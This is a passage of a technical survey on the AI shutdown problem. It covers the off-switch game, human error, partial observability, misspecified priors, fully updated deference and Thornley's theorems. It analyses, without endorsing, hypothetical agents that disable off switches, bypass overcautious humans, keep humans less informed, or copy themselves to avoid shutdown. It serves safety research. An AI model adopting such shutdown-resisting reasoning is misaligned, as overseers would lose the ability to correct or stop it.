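The agent in the 2015 model knows its utility function exactly. A button press changes what it pursues but gives it no reason to think it was pursuing the wrong thing. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) keeps the expected-utility framework, but its robot maximises a human's utility without being sure what she wants, so it learns something about its own goal when she reaches for the off switch.

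The game is a small case of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), which the same researchers introduced that year. Inverse reinforcement learning means working out someone's goals from their behaviour. In the cooperative version, the robot's reward is the human's reward, but the robot can't observe it and must infer it from what she does.

### A press as evidence

The robot can take an action worth $U_a$ to the human. It can act at once, bypassing her by disabling the switch or in some other way. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can tell her its plan and wait for her to either let it proceed or switch it off.

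| Robot's choice | Human switches it off | Human lets it go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | $U_a$ |
| Act | $U_a$ | $U_a$ |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

The human knows $U_a$, but she can't simply write down her utility function for the robot, which has only a probability distribution over the possible values of $U_a$.

Suppose a robot assigns probability 0.8 to an action being worth 10 and probability 0.2 to it being worth −20. Acting at once is worth $0.8 \times 10 - 0.2 \times 20 = 4$. If the human always chooses correctly, waiting for her decision is worth $0.8 \times 10 + 0.2 \times 0 = 8$, because she stops the robot only when the action would be worth −20. Waiting is worth more, so the robot keeps its off switch.

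This human switches the robot off one time in five. If a faulty switch cut the power at random just as often, waiting would be worth only $0.8 \times 4 = 3.2$, and the robot would do better to disable the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues draw the same contrast between a human and a bolt of lightning. If the robot treats the human as a random event, waiting can at best equal its other options. They compare this to the indifference of the 2015 agent. The robot gains from waiting only because the human's decision depends on what the action is worth.

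Researchers often ignore uncertainty about rewards, since an agent that can't learn more about its reward function behaves exactly as if the average of the possible functions were the true one. This doesn't hold for a robot with an off switch, because a press gives the robot new information about its reward function.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues measure the incentive to wait as the difference between the value of waiting and the value of the robot's best alternative:

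$$\Delta = E[\pi(U_a)\,U_a] - \max\{E[U_a],\, 0\}.$$

Here $\pi(U_a)$ is the probability that the human lets an action worth $U_a$ go ahead. For a perfectly rational human this is 1 if the action is good and 0 if it is bad, and the incentive becomes

$$\Delta = \min\{P(U_a > 0)\,E[U_a \mid U_a > 0],\;\; P(U_a < 0)\,E[-U_a \mid U_a < 0]\}.$$

The robot's gain from waiting rather than switching off is the expected benefit from the cases where the action is good. Its gain from waiting rather than acting is the expected harm it avoids in the cases where the action is bad. In the example these gains are 8 and 4, so $\Delta$, the smaller of the two, is 4. Neither gain can be negative, so the robot never loses by waiting for a rational human. If it gives some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad, it strictly prefers to wait, however confident it is. This result is Theorem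 1 of the paper.

According to Corollary 1, if a robot is certain what an action is worth, waiting for the human's decision is optimal only if she is perfectly rational. For example, if the robot is sure it would gain 10 but she would wrongly stop it one time in a hundred, waiting is worth only 9.9, so the robot acts without waiting. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues add that even a robot that knew her utility function exactly might need an off switch, because she might know some fact about the world that makes its plan disastrous.

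The game deals most directly with D2 of the 2015 requirements (do not prevent the press), which the robot satisfies under the assumptions of Theorem 1. D1 (shut down when somebody presses the button) is partly built into the rules, since a robot that waits has to accept the human's decision. The game also covers part of D3 (do not cause the press), because the robot has no incentive to switch itself off when it could wait, but the game has no move for frightening or persuading the human into pressing. It does not address D4, on successors, because the robot builds nothing. D5 has a different meaning here, since the robot has no separate $U_N$ to maximise and its ordinary work already consists of serving the human's utility. Nobody has to choose a reward for shutting down, because the value of a shutdown is its value to the human.

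### How many mistakes can the human make?

Return to the example and suppose the human makes the wrong choice with probability $\varepsilon$, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting is now worth

$$0.8 \times 10 \times (1 - \varepsilon) - 0.2 \times 20 \times \varepsilon = 8 - 12\varepsilon,$$

which is more than 4 only if $\varepsilon$ is below one third.

Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, extended this calculation to any belief and any pattern of human error. They found that five numbers settle the robot's choice: the probability that the action is good, its average value if it is good and if it is bad, and the human's chance of choosing correctly in each case. The inequality printed in the paper contains a misprint, but the expected values in its proof imply that the robot prefers acting to waiting when

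$$P(\text{good}) \cdot E[U_a \mid \text{good}] \cdot \varepsilon_{\text{good}} \;>\; P(\text{bad}) \cdot E[-U_a \mid \text{bad}] \cdot (1 - \varepsilon_{\text{bad}}).$$

The left side is the value lost to the human's wrongful vetoes, and the right side is the value saved by her correct ones. In the example the condition is $8\varepsilon_{\text{good}} > 4(1 - \varepsilon_{\text{bad}})$. The robot still gains by asking a careless human who approves every good action and nine in ten of the bad ones, because waiting is worth 4.4. It does not gain by asking an overcautious human who stops every bad action but also 60% of the good ones, because waiting is then worth only 3.2. For any action the robot would otherwise take, the good cases must outweigh the bad ones, so the same bias against overcautious humans applies. This is awkward for safety, because the robot has the most reason to bypass the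 people most inclined to use the switch.

Wängberg and colleagues represent a human who makes a mistake as a perfectly rational human with the opposite utility function, so that they can use standard game theory. This substitution doesn't affect the numbers, because someone with only two options who picks the wrong one has also picked the worst one.

Real people probably make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues include this in their own model of error, in which the human lets the action go ahead with probability

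$$\pi(U_a) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-U_a/\beta}}.$$

The human makes more errors as $\beta$ increases. In the example, the robot waits as long as $\beta$ is below about 19. At that threshold, the human wrongly stops the good action 37% of the time and wrongly allows the bad one 26% of the time.

Their Theorem 2 gives the incentive to wait when the robot's belief about $U_a$ is a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$:

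$$\Delta = \sigma^2 \, E[\pi'(U_a)] - |\mu| \cdot P(\text{correction}).$$

When the human corrects the robot, she overrules its best guess. The subtracted term is what the robot would lose if random corrections overruled it just as often. The other term is what it gains because her corrections aren't random. This gain depends on $\pi'$, the rate at which her approval becomes more likely as the action gets better. A self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool has little to gain from the toddler's decisions, because it already knows quite well what to do and the toddler's use of a big red off switch would be little evidence of how well it was driving.

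The theorem also implies that confidence and human error work together against the switch. In the running example, we can raise the probability that the action is good and see how many mistakes the robot will put up with:

| Probability that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of waiting for a perfect human | Error rate above which the robot acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 4 | 8 | 33% |
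| 0.95 | 8.5 | 9.5 | 9.5% |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2.0% |
| 0.999 | 9.97 | 9.99 | 0.2% |

Designers could try to prevent this by making the robot less sure than its evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues examined this approach for a robot that gets a noisy reading of its customer's preferences. The robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty gave it a stronger incentive to wait but made it less useful, especially when it had more actions to choose from.

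### Deferring and learning

The human's answer may also mislead the robot even when her judgement is sound. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, adapts an example of Russell's in which an AI assistant, Rob, considers booking an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking is worth something between −10 and 90 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking is worth 40 on average, and asking Alice first is worth 40.5 if her answer always reflects what she wants. If the chance that it doesn't is more than about 1.2%, Rob should book without asking. Rob might mishear her, or she might lie, deceive herself or have strategic reasons to hide what she wants. A designer could build Rob to ignore these possibilities, but an assistant with such a poor model of people would do badly at many real tasks.

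Neth uses the example to distinguish deferring to Alice from learning from her. With a 2% chance of a misleading answer, deferring is worth slightly less than 40. If Rob could hear Alice's answer and then decide for itself, it would lose nothing by asking, but it would book regardless of her answer. A "no" would be accurate about 84% of the time, but booking would still be worth about 2.8 on average because the gain if the "no" were wrong is so much larger than the loss if it were right.

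If engineers build an off switch so that the human's answer takes effect automatically, a robot that calculates that the answer may be misleading has a reason not to ask. Letting the robot decide what to do with the answer removes that reason, but the robot may then ignore a "no".

*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) includes the stage at which the robot learns what the human wants. In a signalling game, a player with private information sends a message, and another player acts on it. Here the human sends a list of comparisons, such as which of two amounts of butter makes a better risotto. The robot uses them to estimate her utility function, then chooses whether to cook a new recipe, keep the old one or leave the decision to her.

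The results of the original game still hold. A robot that is certain of the human's utility never defers to a human who sometimes errs, so uncertainty is necessary for deference to an imperfect human, but not sufficient. If asking reduces utility even slightly, a robot that is certain won't defer even to a perfect human, because deferring would be no better than acting even without that loss. Benavoli and colleagues get similar results when the human can't tell two options apart or judges them by several conflicting standards, although the robot may then be unable to rank its own options.

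Benavoli and colleagues also ran 1,000 simulations in which the robot learned from 30 noisy comparisons. A robot that kept only a single best estimate of the utility function never deferred, as their theorem implies. Robots using three methods that kept a distribution over utility functions sometimes deferred, and the approximations that needed less computation led to much the same decisions as the most accurate method. They conclude that nobody should build AI systems on models that don't represent their own uncertainty. Their analysis assumes that the human and the robot share the same prior beliefs, an assumption they accept is unlikely to hold in real applications.

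### When the robot and the human know different things

In the original game, the human knows everything the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption, because the shutdown problem is most worrying for AI systems that may know a great deal that people don't. In this version, the human and the robot each see only part of the situation. Both are perfectly rational and want the same payoff, and they follow a pair of policies that gives the highest average payoff.

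In one example the human wants to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The robot knows whether the code it has obtained is legacy code, which works only on 1.0, or modern code, which works only on 2.0. The four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
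| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the robot always asks, the human can't tell which code it has. She refuses on version 1.0, where running the code has an average payoff of −1, and agrees on version 2.0, where the average is 2, so the overall average payoff is 1. If the robot instead runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, the human knows that every question concerns modern code, and the average payoff rises to 1.75. So even a robot that wants exactly what a perfectly rational human wants runs code without asking her half the time.

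If the human knows everything that the robot knows, the robot can always defer without loss, even if neither of them knows the full situation. If the robot knows everything that the human knows, it never needs to defer. One might therefore expect that telling the human more would always make the robot defer more. Garber and colleagues disprove this with a second version of the game, which has three versions of the operating system and two types of code:

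| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | 3 |
| Version 2.0 | 3 | 3 |

If the human sees only the first digit of the version number, the robot should ask every time. She agrees on 2.0 and refuses otherwise, for an average payoff of 1. If she sees the whole number, asking every time would raise the average to 7/6, but asking only about type B and running type A without asking raises it to 4/3. She can then infer from being asked that the code is type B, so she can refuse on 1.0 and accept on the other two versions. Her better information therefore makes it more useful for the robot to ask selectively.

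Other remedies can backfire too. A robot with less information of its own may defer less. Letting it send one more kind of message can make a robot that always waits almost never do so, although a robot that can report everything it has seen can always defer again. Changes in what either side knows can cause such reversals even when the human ignores what the robot's questions imply. In that case, extra information can even lower the payoff, which could give the robot a reason to keep her less informed.

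Garber and colleagues prove that such cases exist but leave open how often they occur. They argue that a robot that bypasses the human only when this raises her payoff is still a concern, because a payoff function may not capture everything she wants. In that case, her ability to stop the robot has value that the function leaves out, and the robot will bypass her too readily.

### Does a rational robot want the information?

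Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare Theorem 1 to a classic result about free information. Neth discusses the version that I. J. Good proved in 1967, in which an agent that learns something before it decides can expect to do at least as well as one that decides straight away. The proof assumes that learning doesn't itself lower the agent's utility or change its options, that the agent maximises expected utility, and that it is certain to update by conditionalisation. Under conditionalisation, when the agent learns a fact, its new probability for anything is its old probability given that fact.

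Some agents break these assumptions by design. An agent that gives extra weight to its worst possible outcomes may avoid information, because evidence sometimes points to a false conclusion. An agent that works with ranges of probabilities may also avoid information. Designers could refuse to build such agents, but Neth points out that many people are sensitive to risk and ambiguity in these ways and might want their AI systems to be the same.

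Even an ordinary expected-utility maximiser may not update by exact conditionalisation. Doing so is NP-hard, meaning no known method is efficient in every case, so real systems will at best approximate it. An advanced agent would also realise that it is a physical system whose updating might malfunction. If it gives even a tiny probability to updating wrongly, there is some possible decision for which it should refuse free information.

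This argument proves only that such decisions exist, and they may be so rare or contrived that no real robot ever faces one. Neth replies that a single failure to defer could be catastrophic if it led to an irreversible change, and that nobody has given good reasons to think failures would be extremely rare. This reply is convincing for misleading answers, which are common among people, but weaker for slight errors in updating, because the argument doesn't establish how large an error would have to be to affect an important decision.

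### When the designers make a mistake

People want an off switch mainly in case they have built the machine wrongly. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* therefore examines a robot whose model of human preferences contains a bug. The human's reward depends on a number $\theta$, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The robot is given these probabilities but not the value of $\theta$. A safe action gives a reward of 1. A risky action gives a reward of $2 - 52\theta$, which is either 2 or −50. But one robot in ten has a sign error in its code and calculates the risky action's reward as $2 + 52\theta$, which is either 2 or 54.

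The faulty robot is uncertain about $\theta$, as it should be under CIRL. But it rates the risky action above the safe one whatever $\theta$ is, so nothing the human does can change its choice. In 5% of cases the robot is faulty and $\theta$ is 1, and she loses 50. Since she can never gain more than 2 in the other cases, she would be better off on average without the robot.

Adding a shutdown option doesn't help, because the faulty robot sees no reason to obey. If the designers instead build in a rule that always makes the robot obey a shutdown command, the human can order the safe action and then order a shutdown if the robot takes the risky one. This earns her 0.9 on average. The rule works only as long as the robot can't get round it:

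| Design | What the robot does | Requirement violated |
|---|---|---|
| The robot decides whether to obey | If faulty, it ignores the command | D1 |
| Obedience is built in, but the robot can avoid situations where the button works | If faulty, it avoids them | D2 and D4 |
| Obedience is built in, and shutting down earns a large reward | Even if sound, it shuts down and does no useful work | D3 |

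The faulty robot avoids the button because it calculates that doing so has higher expected utility, given that people occasionally give the wrong order. It violates D4 if it avoids the button by turning itself into a machine without one.

Theorem 1 assumes that a robot's beliefs about the human's utility are sound, so it doesn't apply to this robot. A defender of CIRL could make the robot uncertain about the sign as well, so that a shutdown command would count as evidence of the bug. But a shutdown button is meant for mistakes that the designers didn't foresee. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* answers that the designers would have to include every mistake that might matter in the robot's uncertainty, and that no computer could reason about all of them.

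The paper also considers a check that Milli and colleagues proposed in 2017. The robot follows the human's orders for a trial period and tests whether its model predicts them. If the model does badly, the robot defers to the human permanently. The check catches many errors, but it fails if the robot treats a good action and a bad one as the same. The robot then predicts every order correctly, passes the test and carries out the bad action from then on. If the good action was shutting down, it ignores shutdown commands permanently.

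The paper instead recommends a small shutdown module that programmers can verify separately and that would override the rest of the system. Even if the robot's reward function and prior were wrong, the robot would have no incentive to damage the module and a slight incentive to keep it. The paper suggests that designers could describe such a system within CIRL but doesn't give a design. Neth raises a related difficulty about misleading answers. Whether Rob listens to Alice depends on its prior beliefs about what she wants. Writing a correct prior is presumably as hard as writing a correct reward function, which the off-switch game was meant to make unnecessary.

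### After the robot has learned all it can

Soares and colleagues had already rejected uncertainty about utilities as a solution in 2015, because designers could also set up the uncertainty incorrectly. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* adds that the uncertainty may not last. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) presents this argument as a response by Yudkowsky's organisation, MIRI, to Russell's group at Berkeley, CHAI.

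The argument starts with a case in which uncertainty gives an AI reason to allow shutdown. The AI thinks that one of three utility functions, $U_1$, $U_2$ or $U_3$, is right, and that the humans' goals fit whichever it is. It begins to pursue $U_1$ and sees its programmers walking towards the shutdown button. It concludes that $U_1$ is wrong and that $U_2$ and $U_3$ are equally likely. If no outcome does well under both, the AI should let the programmers shut it down, because they will pursue the right function. Even if they are much less capable than the AI, they can still do better than its compromise between $U_2$ and $U_3$.

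This requires functions that really conflict. If $U_2$ counted only paperclips and $U_3$ only staples, the AI could fill half the universe with each and would probably do better on average than any likely human plan.

But the AI has another option. It can avoid the shutdown, study the humans until it knows which function is right, and then pursue that function itself. With some invented numbers, where 100 is the best possible result under the right function, the AI's choice might look like this:

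| Policy | Expected value to the AI |
|---|---|
| Compromise between $U_2$ and $U_3$ | 40 |
| Shut down and leave the rest to the humans | 60 |
| Avoid shutdown, learn which function is right, then pursue it | 90 |

In the off-switch game, the human's decision is the robot's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest that a robot with other sources might disable its switch, learn from them and then decide. In the running example, suppose that the robot could find out for certain whether the action is good, but that doing so would reduce the payoff by $k$. Bypassing the human is then worth $8 - k$, and waiting for her is worth $8 - 12\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the probability that she errs. If she errs 5% of the time, the robot bypasses her whenever $k$ is less than 0.6.

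An AI that is still learning what humans want has a reason to resist shutdown if it can foresee that it will eventually know enough to stop deferring to them, because staying on would let it act on that knowledge later. According to Arbital, a sufficiently intelligent AI will be exactly as corrigible as if it already had the utility function that all the available evidence would lead it to. It would also resist changes to its learning rule, just as an agent with a fixed utility function resists changes to that function.

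One could try to prevent this by making the AI believe it can't learn which function is right. But the AI defers because it thinks humans act on the right function, and if they do, it can learn the function by watching them. If humans did only things that suited every remaining function, the AI couldn't learn from their behaviour which one was right, but it could probably find something that suited all of them even better. And if no observation could settle the question, the AI would maximise the average of the remaining functions.

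The machine also has to be uncertain about the right things. Astral Codex Ten describes an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour and is unsure only about the colour. It may be keen to ask people about colours, but their answers won't make it doubt that it should make paperclips.

Defenders of the approach can reply that a robot with a well-specified prior avoids this problem. If it gives some probability to what people really want, and correctly models how their behaviour reflects it, evidence will lead it towards the right utility function, and it will then no longer need correction. According to Arbital, this is true, and such a prior might be much simpler to write than a full description of human values, but as of 2017 nobody had a formal proposal that survived scrutiny.

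With a good prior, the robot might also remain somewhat uncertain for a long time. Benavoli and colleagues note that comparisons between options show how a person ranks them but not her exact utility function, so some doubt remains however many comparisons the robot sees. People also face new situations in which they haven't yet expressed any preference, and they may notice facts the robot has missed. As long as the robot can learn something from a person's decision that it can't learn more easily elsewhere, it has a reason to wait for that decision.

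This reply works if the robot has a good prior, because it then stops deferring only when it knows better, and little is lost. With a bad prior, the robot may stop deferring while it is still wrong, and its own calculations then give it no reason to let anybody intervene. The off-switch game can't help with a bad prior, because Theorem 1 assumes that the robot's beliefs are sound. Uncertainty therefore gives a robot good reason to consult people while it learns, but it is a poor substitute for a shutdown button that has to work when the learning has gone wrong.

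Arbital suggests that the AI would need the stranger belief that its reasoning about its own goal will go wrong even after it has taken the humans' wish to shut it down into account. The article compares this to the Death in Damascus problem in decision theory. Death, an excellent predictor, tells a man that he will die in whichever city he chooses, Damascus or Aleppo, so each choice looks wrong as soon as he makes it. For the AI, every choice except shutting down would have to look wrong in this way. Some non-standard decision theories can represent the man's dilemma, but the article leaves open whether any of them could produce an AI that reasons like this about shutdown.

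## Which assumptions make an agent care about its shutdown button?

The proposals so far each start from a particular utility function or a particular kind of uncertainty, and each has faults of its own. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, asks a more general question: which features of an agent's preferences give it a reason to interfere with its button at all? Thornley, a philosopher at Oxford, states the problem as designing agents that

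1. shut down when somebody presses a shutdown button,
2. don't try to prevent or cause the press, and
3. otherwise pursue goals competently.

Condition 1 is D1, and condition 2 combines D2 and D3. Condition 3 is a looser form of D5, since an agent can be competent without gaining the last 0.01 of $U_N$. None of the conditions covers D4, on successors, so an agent that wrote unstoppable software for the machines on the 2015 building site could meet all three, provided it left its own button alone. Thornley notes that he also leaves out other requirements from the 2015 paper, such as repairing the button and letting people modify the agent.

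Decision theorists usually study how people actually choose or how a rational agent would choose. Thornley wants them also to work out how we want artificial agents to choose and how to build agents that choose that way, which he calls constructive decision theory. He counts the 2015 paper and the off-switch game as early examples. He proves that any agent satisfying certain conditions will tend to interfere with its shutdown button. An agent that reliably leaves the button alone must therefore violate at least one of them, so designers can ask of each condition whether they could train a useful agent to violate it and whether violating it would help keep the agent under control. The proofs also imply that we should be no more confident that an agent will leave its button alone than that it violates at least one condition.

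### A choice that affects only the button

The first proof is set in what Thornley calls a shutdown-influencing state. The agent can try to prevent a press, leave the button alone, or try to cause a press. If somebody presses the button, the agent shuts down at once; otherwise it carries on. The agent's choice of action changes only the probability of a press, not what happens in either case.

Suppose the probability of a press is 0.1 if the agent tries to prevent it, 0.5 if it leaves the button alone and 0.9 if it tries to cause it. The table gives the value of each action for an agent that wants to continue and for one that wants to stop:

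| Action | Chance of a press | Continuing worth 10, shutdown 0 | Continuing worth 0, shutdown 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent | 0.1 | 9 | 1 |
| Leave | 0.5 | 5 | 5 |
| Cause | 0.9 | 1 | 9 |

Manipulation costs nothing here, so even a tiny preference is enough.

An expected-utility maximiser obviously behaves like this. Thornley's First Theorem reaches the same result for agents that may not assign numbers to outcomes at all. It concerns lotteries, which are probability distributions over trajectories (complete courses of situations and actions), where the probabilities are the agent's own beliefs. There are six premises:

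| Premise | In plain words |
|---|---|
| Option Set Independence | Whether the agent prefers one lottery to another doesn't depend on what else is on offer. |
| Backward Induction | The agent thinks at least one step ahead. It predicts what it would do or get after each action and judges the action by that. |
| Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation | If two trajectories differ only in whether the agent tried to influence the button, it is indifferent between them. |
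| Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries | Moving probability between prospects that the agent is indifferent between makes no difference to it. |
| Transitivity | If the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z. |
| Better Chances | The agent prefers X to Y if and only if it prefers a higher chance of X, with Y as the alternative, to a lower one. |

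The third premise allows the agent to care a great deal about whether somebody presses the button, and rules out only a dislike of the attempt itself.

The proof assumes that the agent prefers the outcome it expects if nobody presses the button to the outcome it expects if somebody does.

1. The three actions lead to the same futures after a press, apart from the record of what the agent tried. The agent doesn't mind that record, so it is indifferent between these futures. The same holds for the futures without a press. By Transitivity, its preference for no press therefore holds whichever action it takes.
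2. Take the futures that follow leaving the button alone. By Better Chances, the agent would rather have them with a 0.1 chance of a press than with a 0.5 chance.
3. Replace those futures with the ones that follow an attempt to prevent the press. The agent is indifferent to the exchange, so its preference survives.
4. By Backward Induction, the agent sees preventing the press as exactly this lottery with the 0.1 chance, so it prefers preventing to leaving the button alone. The same argument shows that it prefers preventing to causing.

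Thornley assumes that an agent never chooses an action when it prefers another available one. Under this assumption, an agent that prefers what it expects if the shutdown button is not pressed will reliably choose to prevent the press, and an agent that prefers what it expects after a press will choose to cause one.

These premises don't require the agent to prefer either continuing or shutting down. Because Better Chances holds in both directions, an agent with no preference between the two also has none between the three actions. According to a comment on *The Shutdown Problem: Three Theorems*, an earlier version of the paper on the forum LessWrong, this is the aim. An agent that has no preference between its actions in such a state won't resist people's attempts to shut it down. The First Theorem therefore leaves the question of whether a useful agent can lack preferences about shutdown.

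### Why useful agents care about shutdown

The Second Theorem keeps Option Set Independence and Transitivity and adds Completeness, which means that for any two lotteries the agent likes one at least as much as the other. It then states that for any two lotteries $X$ and $Y$ between which such an agent lacks a preference:

1. Any lottery it prefers to $X$, it also prefers to $Y$.
2. Any lottery it likes less than $X$, it also likes less than $Y$.
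3. Any lottery it prefers to $Y$, it also prefers to $X$.
4. Any lottery it likes less than $Y$, it also likes less than $X$.

The short proof relies mainly on Completeness. An agent that lacks a preference between two options is either exactly indifferent or has a preferential gap, which persists when either option gets slightly better. Completeness rules out gaps, leaving only exact indifference. By Transitivity, an exactly indifferent agent gains a preference as soon as either option gets slightly better or worse.

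Thornley applies this to an agent trained to discover facts. To be useful, it must prefer more facts to fewer, at least when it compares trajectories of the same length. Suppose it can discover between 0 and 5 facts before either an early or a late shutdown. That gives six short trajectories and six long ones, so there are 36 ways to pair a short one with a long one. If the agent were indifferent between 3 facts and an early shutdown and 2 facts and a late one, it would prefer 4 facts and an early shutdown to 2 facts and a late one. Each long trajectory can therefore tie with at most one short one, so the agent has a preference in at least 30 of the 36 pairs.

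A real agent's preferences would be less tidy, but the same pattern would hold. The more finely an agent distinguishes good work from bad, the fewer exact ties there can be between stopping and carrying on. Thornley (2025) calls the exact tie "a knife edge" in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*. The fixed reward in the 2015 model had the same problem.

### How much would the agent pay?

In reality, interfering with a button takes time and energy that the agent could spend on its task. This might seem to protect the button, but the Third Theorem shows how an agent's patience works against that protection. It represents a trajectory as a list of the utilities the agent gets at each step, ending with "shutdown" if somebody presses the button. Patience is the willingness to trade earlier utility for later utility, and Thornley writes it as two preferences:

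1. The agent prefers $\langle a,\, i-e,\, b,\, j+ke,\, c \rangle$ to $\langle a,\, i,\, b,\, j,\, c \rangle$.
2. The agent prefers $\langle a,\, i,\, b,\, j,\, c \rangle$ to $\langle a,\, i+e,\, b,\, j-le,\, c \rangle$.

Here $a$, $b$ and $c$ are sequences of utilities, $i$ is the utility at one earlier step, and $j$ is the utility at one later step. The agent will give up $e$ at the earlier step to gain $ke$ at the later one. It will refuse an extra $e$ at the earlier step if accepting it means losing $le$ at the later one.

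The theorem covers any agent that satisfies Option Set Independence, Completeness, Transitivity and a premise called Pareto Indifference, by which two trajectories with the same utility at every step and the same time of shutdown are equally good. For every set of values for which both patience preferences hold, at least one of these is true:

1. The agent prefers $\langle a,\, i-e,\, b,\, j+ke,\, c \rangle$ to $\langle a,\, i,\, b,\, \text{shutdown} \rangle$.
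2. The agent prefers $\langle a,\, i,\, b,\, \text{shutdown} \rangle$ to $\langle a,\, i+e,\, b,\, j-le,\, c \rangle$.

The more patient the agent is, the smaller $k$ and $l$ can be under the theorem, so $e$ can be larger for given values of $ke$ and $le$.

The proof compares the original trajectory $\langle a, i, b, j, c \rangle$ with the one that ends in shutdown after $b$. By Completeness, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent. If it prefers to carry on, it likes the patient version of carrying on even more, so by Transitivity it would give up $e$ to avoid the shutdown. If it prefers the shutdown, it likes the impatient version of carrying on even less, and would forgo an extra $e$ to get the shutdown. If it is indifferent, both results follow. Neither result would follow if the agent had a preferential gap between the two trajectories, which Completeness rules out.

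In Thornley's example, the fact-finding agent would rather discover 101 facts at the second step than 50 at the first, which requires little patience. It is also indifferent between shutting down now and shutting down after one more step in which it discovers nothing. It would therefore give up all 50 facts at the first step to prevent a shutdown at the second and discover 101 facts instead.

The Third Theorem compares trajectories and contains no action that manipulates a button, so it does not establish whether an agent will have an opportunity to manipulate one. In the abstract of an April 2024 preprint, Thornley wrote that the three theorems "show" that agents like these will often try to prevent or cause a button press. In the published version he wrote "suggest", which is more accurate because no proof can establish how often such opportunities will arise.

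If patience is the problem, designers could try making the agent impatient. Suppose an agent discovers one fact per step and expects somebody to press the button after this step. It can prevent shutdown permanently by spending this step on the button instead of on its task. If each step of delay multiplies a fact's value by $\gamma$, preventing shutdown loses the agent 1 now and gains it $\gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots = \gamma/(1-\gamma)$ later. At $\gamma = 0.9$ the gain is 9, so the agent prevents the press. At $\gamma = 0.4$ the gain is only about 0.67, so it leaves the button alone. But at $\gamma = 0.4$ it would also rather discover one fact now than two at the next step, which would make it of little use to most people. Thornley finds impatience promising, but only if people can keep the agent's actual loss from manipulating the button larger than a usefully patient agent would accept.

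### Which premise could a designer give up?

The main kinds of solution escape the theorems at different points:

| Design | Premise it gives up | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Utility indifference | Option Set Independence | It neglects successors and may manage the news. |
| A trained aversion to manipulating the button | Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation | The aversion may be too narrow or too weak. |
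| An impatient agent | Patience, for most trades | It won't work towards distant results. |
| An agent with few preferences of any kind | None, but the Second Theorem then implies few preferences about shutdown | It can't tell good work from bad. |
| An agent with incomplete preferences | Completeness | It has to remain competent despite its preferential gaps. |

Utility indifference is in the first row because its correction makes the value of a shutdown depend on the alternatives, so the shutdown's place in the agent's ranking depends on them too.

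Dropping the other premises is less promising. An agent that violated Backward Induction couldn't think even one step ahead, and Thornley regards Better Chances as a minimum for sensible action under uncertainty. He allows that a useful agent might violate Transitivity or the premise about shifted probabilities, but can't see how this would keep the agent from interfering with the button. His later proposal, POST, drops Completeness.

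The table omits the off-switch game because the First Theorem doesn't apply to it. If the robot waits and a rational human lets it proceed, its action must be good, but if it bypasses her, the action may be harmful. The robot's choice therefore changes what it can expect when nobody switches it off, which the definition of a shutdown-influencing state rules out.

### What if somebody asks the agent to stop?

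Because of this exception, a critic can accept all three proofs and still deny that they show a dangerous agent would be hard to stop. The First Theorem describes an agent that nobody has spoken to yet, and a request to shut down changes both the agent's beliefs and its options.

Whether an agent tries to prevent or cause its own shutdown depends partly on its beliefs. Suppose an agent values ordinary operation at 10, shutdown at 0 and a catastrophe at −1,000. If it gives catastrophe a probability of one in a thousand, continuing to operate is worth about 9, and by the First Theorem it will try to prevent a press of the button. Then its operators urgently ask it to stop. People rarely do this without a reason, so the agent raises its probability of catastrophe to 2%, which makes continuing worth −10.2. All six premises still hold, so by the same theorem the agent will now try to cause the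 press.

A request also becomes part of the trajectory. An agent might not care whether it tries to block the button when nobody has mentioned it, but still care a lot whether it obeys or defies an order. Such an agent violates Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation once somebody has made a request about the button. Some general respect for what people want would be enough to cause this, even if its designers never trained it to dislike tampering with buttons in particular.

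The critic can also object that Thornley only gives reasons to doubt that anyone can build agents that *always* do what people want. The argument needs the much stronger claim that an agent would care so little about people that it would go on to cause a catastrophe after an emphatic warning.

If the worry is existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or something comparably permanent, the problem to solve is also narrower than Thornley's. It is to design agents that

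1. shut down on request in circumstances where their actions would lead to an existential catastrophe,
2. don't try to prevent such requests in those circumstances, and
3. otherwise pursue goals competently.

This version keeps D1 and D2 only for the most serious cases, drops D3 and D4, and again loosens D5. An agent that ignored an order to stop tidying a spreadsheet would fail Thornley's version but might pass this one. Anyone arguing from the theorems to a high risk of extinction would have to show that the narrower problem is also hard.

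The narrower version may be less separate from the ordinary one than it looks, because a catastrophe can result from steps that seemed harmless when the agent took them. For example, an agent that copies itself to another server to avoid a routine shutdown isn't yet causing a catastrophe, but if its later actions threaten one, people may no longer have a working button. Designers would then need the agent to behave well in many ordinary cases to be sure that it will in extreme ones.

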